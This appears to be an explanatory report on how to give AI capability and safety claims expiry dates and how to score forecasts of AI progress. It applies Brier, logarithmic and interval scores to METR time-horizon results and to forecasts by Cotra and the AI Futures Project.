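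A claim should have an expiry date in case something changes without anyone noticing, and the date should depend on the safety margin. Suppose a developer writes that the best available models have a time horizon of 40 hours, and it considers 120 hours dangerous. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, new models would reach 120 hours in less than six months. The claim should expire well before then, perhaps after three or four months, because the growth rate is uncertain.

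Anthropic's required risk reports follow a schedule of this kind, with a new one due every three to six months. Each report can be published up to 30 days after its coverage date, so its contents can be about seven months old when the next one appears. If the best models' horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows nearly fourfold in that time.

Between reports, Anthropic must analyse any significantly more capable model when it releases the model publicly. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. A slow assessment therefore postpones the deadline, even if the model is already in use. The rule for internal models doesn't cover chemical or biological weapons.

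These rules deal well with two of the five events, the passing of time and the arrival of a more capable model. Further training counts only if it makes the model significantly more capable or riskier. Neither a new public scaffold nor wider access to a model Anthropic has already covered triggers an analysis. Anthropic has promised that if it loosens a safeguard described in a report, it will track and report the change, though generally not until the next report.

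Each report must also look back at changes in safeguards, decisions to use certain models internally, and missed goals on the company's safety roadmap. That list doesn't include checking whether the previous report's capability estimates were right. This check would take little work and would show readers how much to trust the next set of estimates.

### How evaluations fall behind

Evaluators can keep to their schedule and still detect a capability late. In Bova's simulations, evaluators with a limited budget who kept to their usual practice ran this risk. He illustrated the simulations with METR's data on long tasks.

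A small budget can delay action. Suppose a developer will act once it is 95% confident that its newest model completes more than half of 40-hour tasks. With only 10 such tasks, the model must pass at least 9, because a model with a true success rate of 50% would pass 8 or more about 5.5% of the time. A model needs a true success rate of about 84% to have an even chance of passing at least 9. With 100 tasks, the model must pass at least 59, and a true success rate of about 59% gives it an even chance of doing so.

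Suppose also that each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success. At the recent rate, models then take ten months (about 2.8 doublings) to go from 50% to 84% success, and two months to go from 50% to 59%. The larger test therefore gives about eight months' more warning, but it needs 90 more tasks. If one expert does each of those tasks once to measure its length, the 90 tasks take 3,600 hours of work.

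METR's logistic curve, which Bova recommends where it is appropriate, avoids some of this cost by using shorter tasks. This depends on success rates falling with task length as the curve assumes. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises roughly as assumed, except for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long. They recommend checking this with diagnostic plots, especially as benchmarks add longer tasks.

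A developer that acts when it can't rule out the capability will tend to act too early instead of too late. With 10 tasks, it can rule out a success rate of 50% only if the model passes no more than one, so it would probably act about ten months before models reach 50%. More tasks would reduce that gap, and would also shorten the delay for a developer that waits for proof.

### Scoring yes-or-no forecasts

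A forecast of 90% can be sound even if the event doesn't happen, since about one such event in ten shouldn't. It therefore takes many forecasts to judge a forecaster, and a rule for scoring them. For yes-or-no questions, the usual rule is the Brier score:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

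Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that a downloadable model will pass a certain hacking test by the end of 2027. If one does, the score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If none does, the score is 0.3² = 0.09.

Forecasters can't improve their expected score by reporting a probability they don't believe. If this forecaster believes 30%, she expects a score of 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21. Reporting 10% to seem reassuring or 50% to seem cautious would raise her expected score to 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

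One question usually reveals little about a forecaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave AI a 50% chance of reaching 55% on FrontierMath by 2027, and that forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Their 75% forecast for 2030 is more informative, since it scores 0.06 if they are right and 0.56 if they are wrong. In early 2026, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. If it doesn't, she scores 0.01, while someone who said 3% scores 0.001. It would take dozens of similar questions to tell which of them had better judgement.

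Another proper rule, the logarithmic score, penalizes overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score does. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who was 90% sure and wrong scores 2.3, and someone who was 99.9% sure and wrong scores 6.9. Their Brier scores are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.998. METR in effect uses the logarithmic score to fit its curves, which is why a few failures on easy tasks affected the horizon of Opus 4.6 so much.

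Researchers can use the same scoring rules to choose between methods without waiting for future results. METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted several kinds of curve to the rest, and scored each curve's predictions for the missing family. Curves with the same steepness for every model scored best on both squared error and the logarithmic score, although METR's standard method fits a separate steepness for each model.

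### Scoring ranges

A forecaster who gives a range can always include the right answer by making the range enormous. The interval score therefore charges for width as well as for misses:

interval score = width of the range + (2 ÷ α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

In this formula, α is the probability the forecaster assigns to results outside the range. For an 80% range, α is 0.2, so each percentage point by which the result misses the range adds 10 to the forecast's score. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% range of 40% to 60% for a model's next test result, and another gives 30% to 70%. If the result is 55%, the narrow range gets a score of 20 and the wide one gets 40, and lower is again better. If the result is 63%, the narrow range gets 20 + 10 × 3 = 50, and the wide one still gets 40.

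For time horizons, forecasters should use base-2 logarithms to measure both the width of the forecast range and the size of any miss in doublings. If they used hours instead, an outcome at twice the top of the range would add a far larger penalty than one at half the bottom, although both miss the range by a factor of two.

### Cotra's forecast of time horizons

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, her 20th percentile about 15 hours and her 80th percentile about 40 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but she chose a higher median because growth might have sped up.

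Her two percentiles form a 60% range, so α is 0.4 and each doubling by which the outcome misses the range adds 5 to her score. The range's width is log₂(40) − log₂(15), or about 1.4 doublings. Faisal reports that METR's latest result, from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, is about one work week for GPT-6 Astra. If that means 40 hours, the outcome is exactly at the top of her range and she scores 1.4.

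| Outcome | Miss, in doublings | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 0 | 1.4 |
| 40 hours | 0 | 1.4 |
| 50 hours | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| 80 hours | 1 | 6.4 |
| 100 hours | 1.3 | 8.0 |

Her adjustment for faster growth improved her score. A range of the same width centred on 18 hours, near the old trend, would have ended at about 29 hours and scored 3.6.

This score is provisional. METR could measure a stronger model before the year ends, and "about a work week" is too vague to show which side of 40 hours the result is on. METR has also changed its tasks since January 14, so 40 hours on the new suite may not equal 40 hours on the suite she had in mind. Most of the long tasks have estimated lengths, and METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true length, which is a wide margin for a result at the edge of the range.

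Opus 4.6 came out in February and solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. Cotra then called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year-end horizon would be over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. So far her original range looks better than her revision. She had good reason to revise, though, and an outcome of 80 hours would be closer to 100 than to 40 in doublings. The interval score can't compare the two forecasts because "over 100 hours" had no upper bound or probability.

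She also doubted that time horizons would remain meaningful for projects that take weeks, because people usually divide such projects among a team. A colleague had suggested measuring how long a large team would take instead. If METR adopts that measure, forecasts in the old unit will have to be converted or left unscored.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times in 2026, and not all the revisions were about the same event. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. That milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

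The group had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, but nobody knew which horizon would be long enough for an Automated Coder. By the summer, it was giving most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that the current factor was 2, that its excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that the factor needed was 20. The excess therefore had to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gave a date in the spring of 2028, close to his earlier one.

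The group also clarified what it was forecasting. Its notes had implied that the dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns, such as government action, but some members had assumed there would be none. From then on, the group gave all its dates on the assumption that AI would develop as fast as technically possible. The dates are therefore projections, and nobody will be able to score them if governments or companies slow AI down.

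The largest revision came on November 10, after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) switched to forecasting a stronger milestone, a "Superhuman AI Researcher" that could replace the best human researchers. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. All of them now think it will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

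Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI was making research progress 1.7 times as fast in November, a much larger speed-up than they had forecast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large at under 4%. If METR's figures are right, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92, close to the worst possible. Lifland and colleagues examined several explanations for the failure but reached no strong conclusion.

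One of their new estimates comes from the same model. They kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November, and the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher in these was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May, the date moved later. Filtering simulations this way is reasonable if the model is broadly right, but a result that had a 4% chance under the model is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone had been 80% sure of the model and 20% sure of a rival account under which the result had a 30% chance. Their confidence in the model should fall to (0.8 × 0.04) ÷ (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3), or about 35%.

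Lifland and colleagues also made simpler extrapolations, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These depend less on the failed model, so their rough agreement supports an earlier date. However, most of them use data from one company, Anthropic, so they would share any error in that data.

The group's best-known forecast, the AI 2027 scenario, shows how much a score can depend on which outcome is measured. In the summer, the group judged from a range of measures that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario. In November, Lifland and colleagues found that AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Naam calculates that the scenario's time horizons, at an 80% success rate, are 111 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 114 times as long as the horizon on Google's. These findings are compatible, since internal work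 is messier than the tasks on which such horizons are usually measured. But a critic or a defender could choose whichever comparison suited them, so a forecast needs to name its outcome measure in advance.

### Estimates that nobody can check yet

A forecast can be scored on its deadline, but an estimate of what a model can do now can be scored only when someone measures the same capability better. The better measurement might use more tasks, stronger elicitation, or a trial of the dangerous use itself instead of a substitute.

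The evaluator should state in advance which measurement will be used to score an estimate, including which version of it. Suppose somebody had estimated GPT-5's time horizon at between two and a half and four hours. The estimate would have been wrong by METR's first figure, 2 hours 17 minutes, but right by its January figure of about three and a half hours. The later measurement also should not share the estimate's errors. If both rely on the same overestimated task lengths, they can agree and still be wrong.

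Once a developer withdraws a model, outsiders can no longer run new tests to improve on earlier measurements, as METR found when it tried to re-estimate its older horizons. Developers could prevent this by keeping each model they have made important claims about and giving evaluators access to it. They could at least keep the records of test runs so someone could rescore them.

Confidentiality can also prevent outsiders from checking a claim. Because of the redactions, they may never be able to verify METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic. Anthropic could promise to release the evidence after a year or two, when it would be less useful to competitors.

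If no better measurement arrives, the estimate should stay unscored. Forecasters should report how many of their estimates remain unscored, because a good average score means little if it covers only the questions that were easy to settle. They can also pair an estimate with a prediction that can be checked, such as the result of the next scheduled test of the same model. A good score on that prediction is some evidence for the estimate, but only to the extent that the test resembles the real danger.

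A forecast can be scored provisionally if someone can estimate the probability that the outcome occurred. Suppose independent reviewers think there is a 50% chance that AI was speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. A forecast of 4% then has an expected Brier score of 0.5 × 0.92 + 0.5 × 0.002, or about 0.46, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. The score depends on the reviewers' opinion, so it should be labeled with their names and a date, and revised if they learn more.

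An unchecked estimate also needs an expiry date. Suppose a developer wrote in 2026 that a model gives novices no meaningful help with biological weapons. If nobody has run a trial by the expiry date, the developer should stop repeating the claim. It can still report the original test results and say that nobody has tested the claim since.
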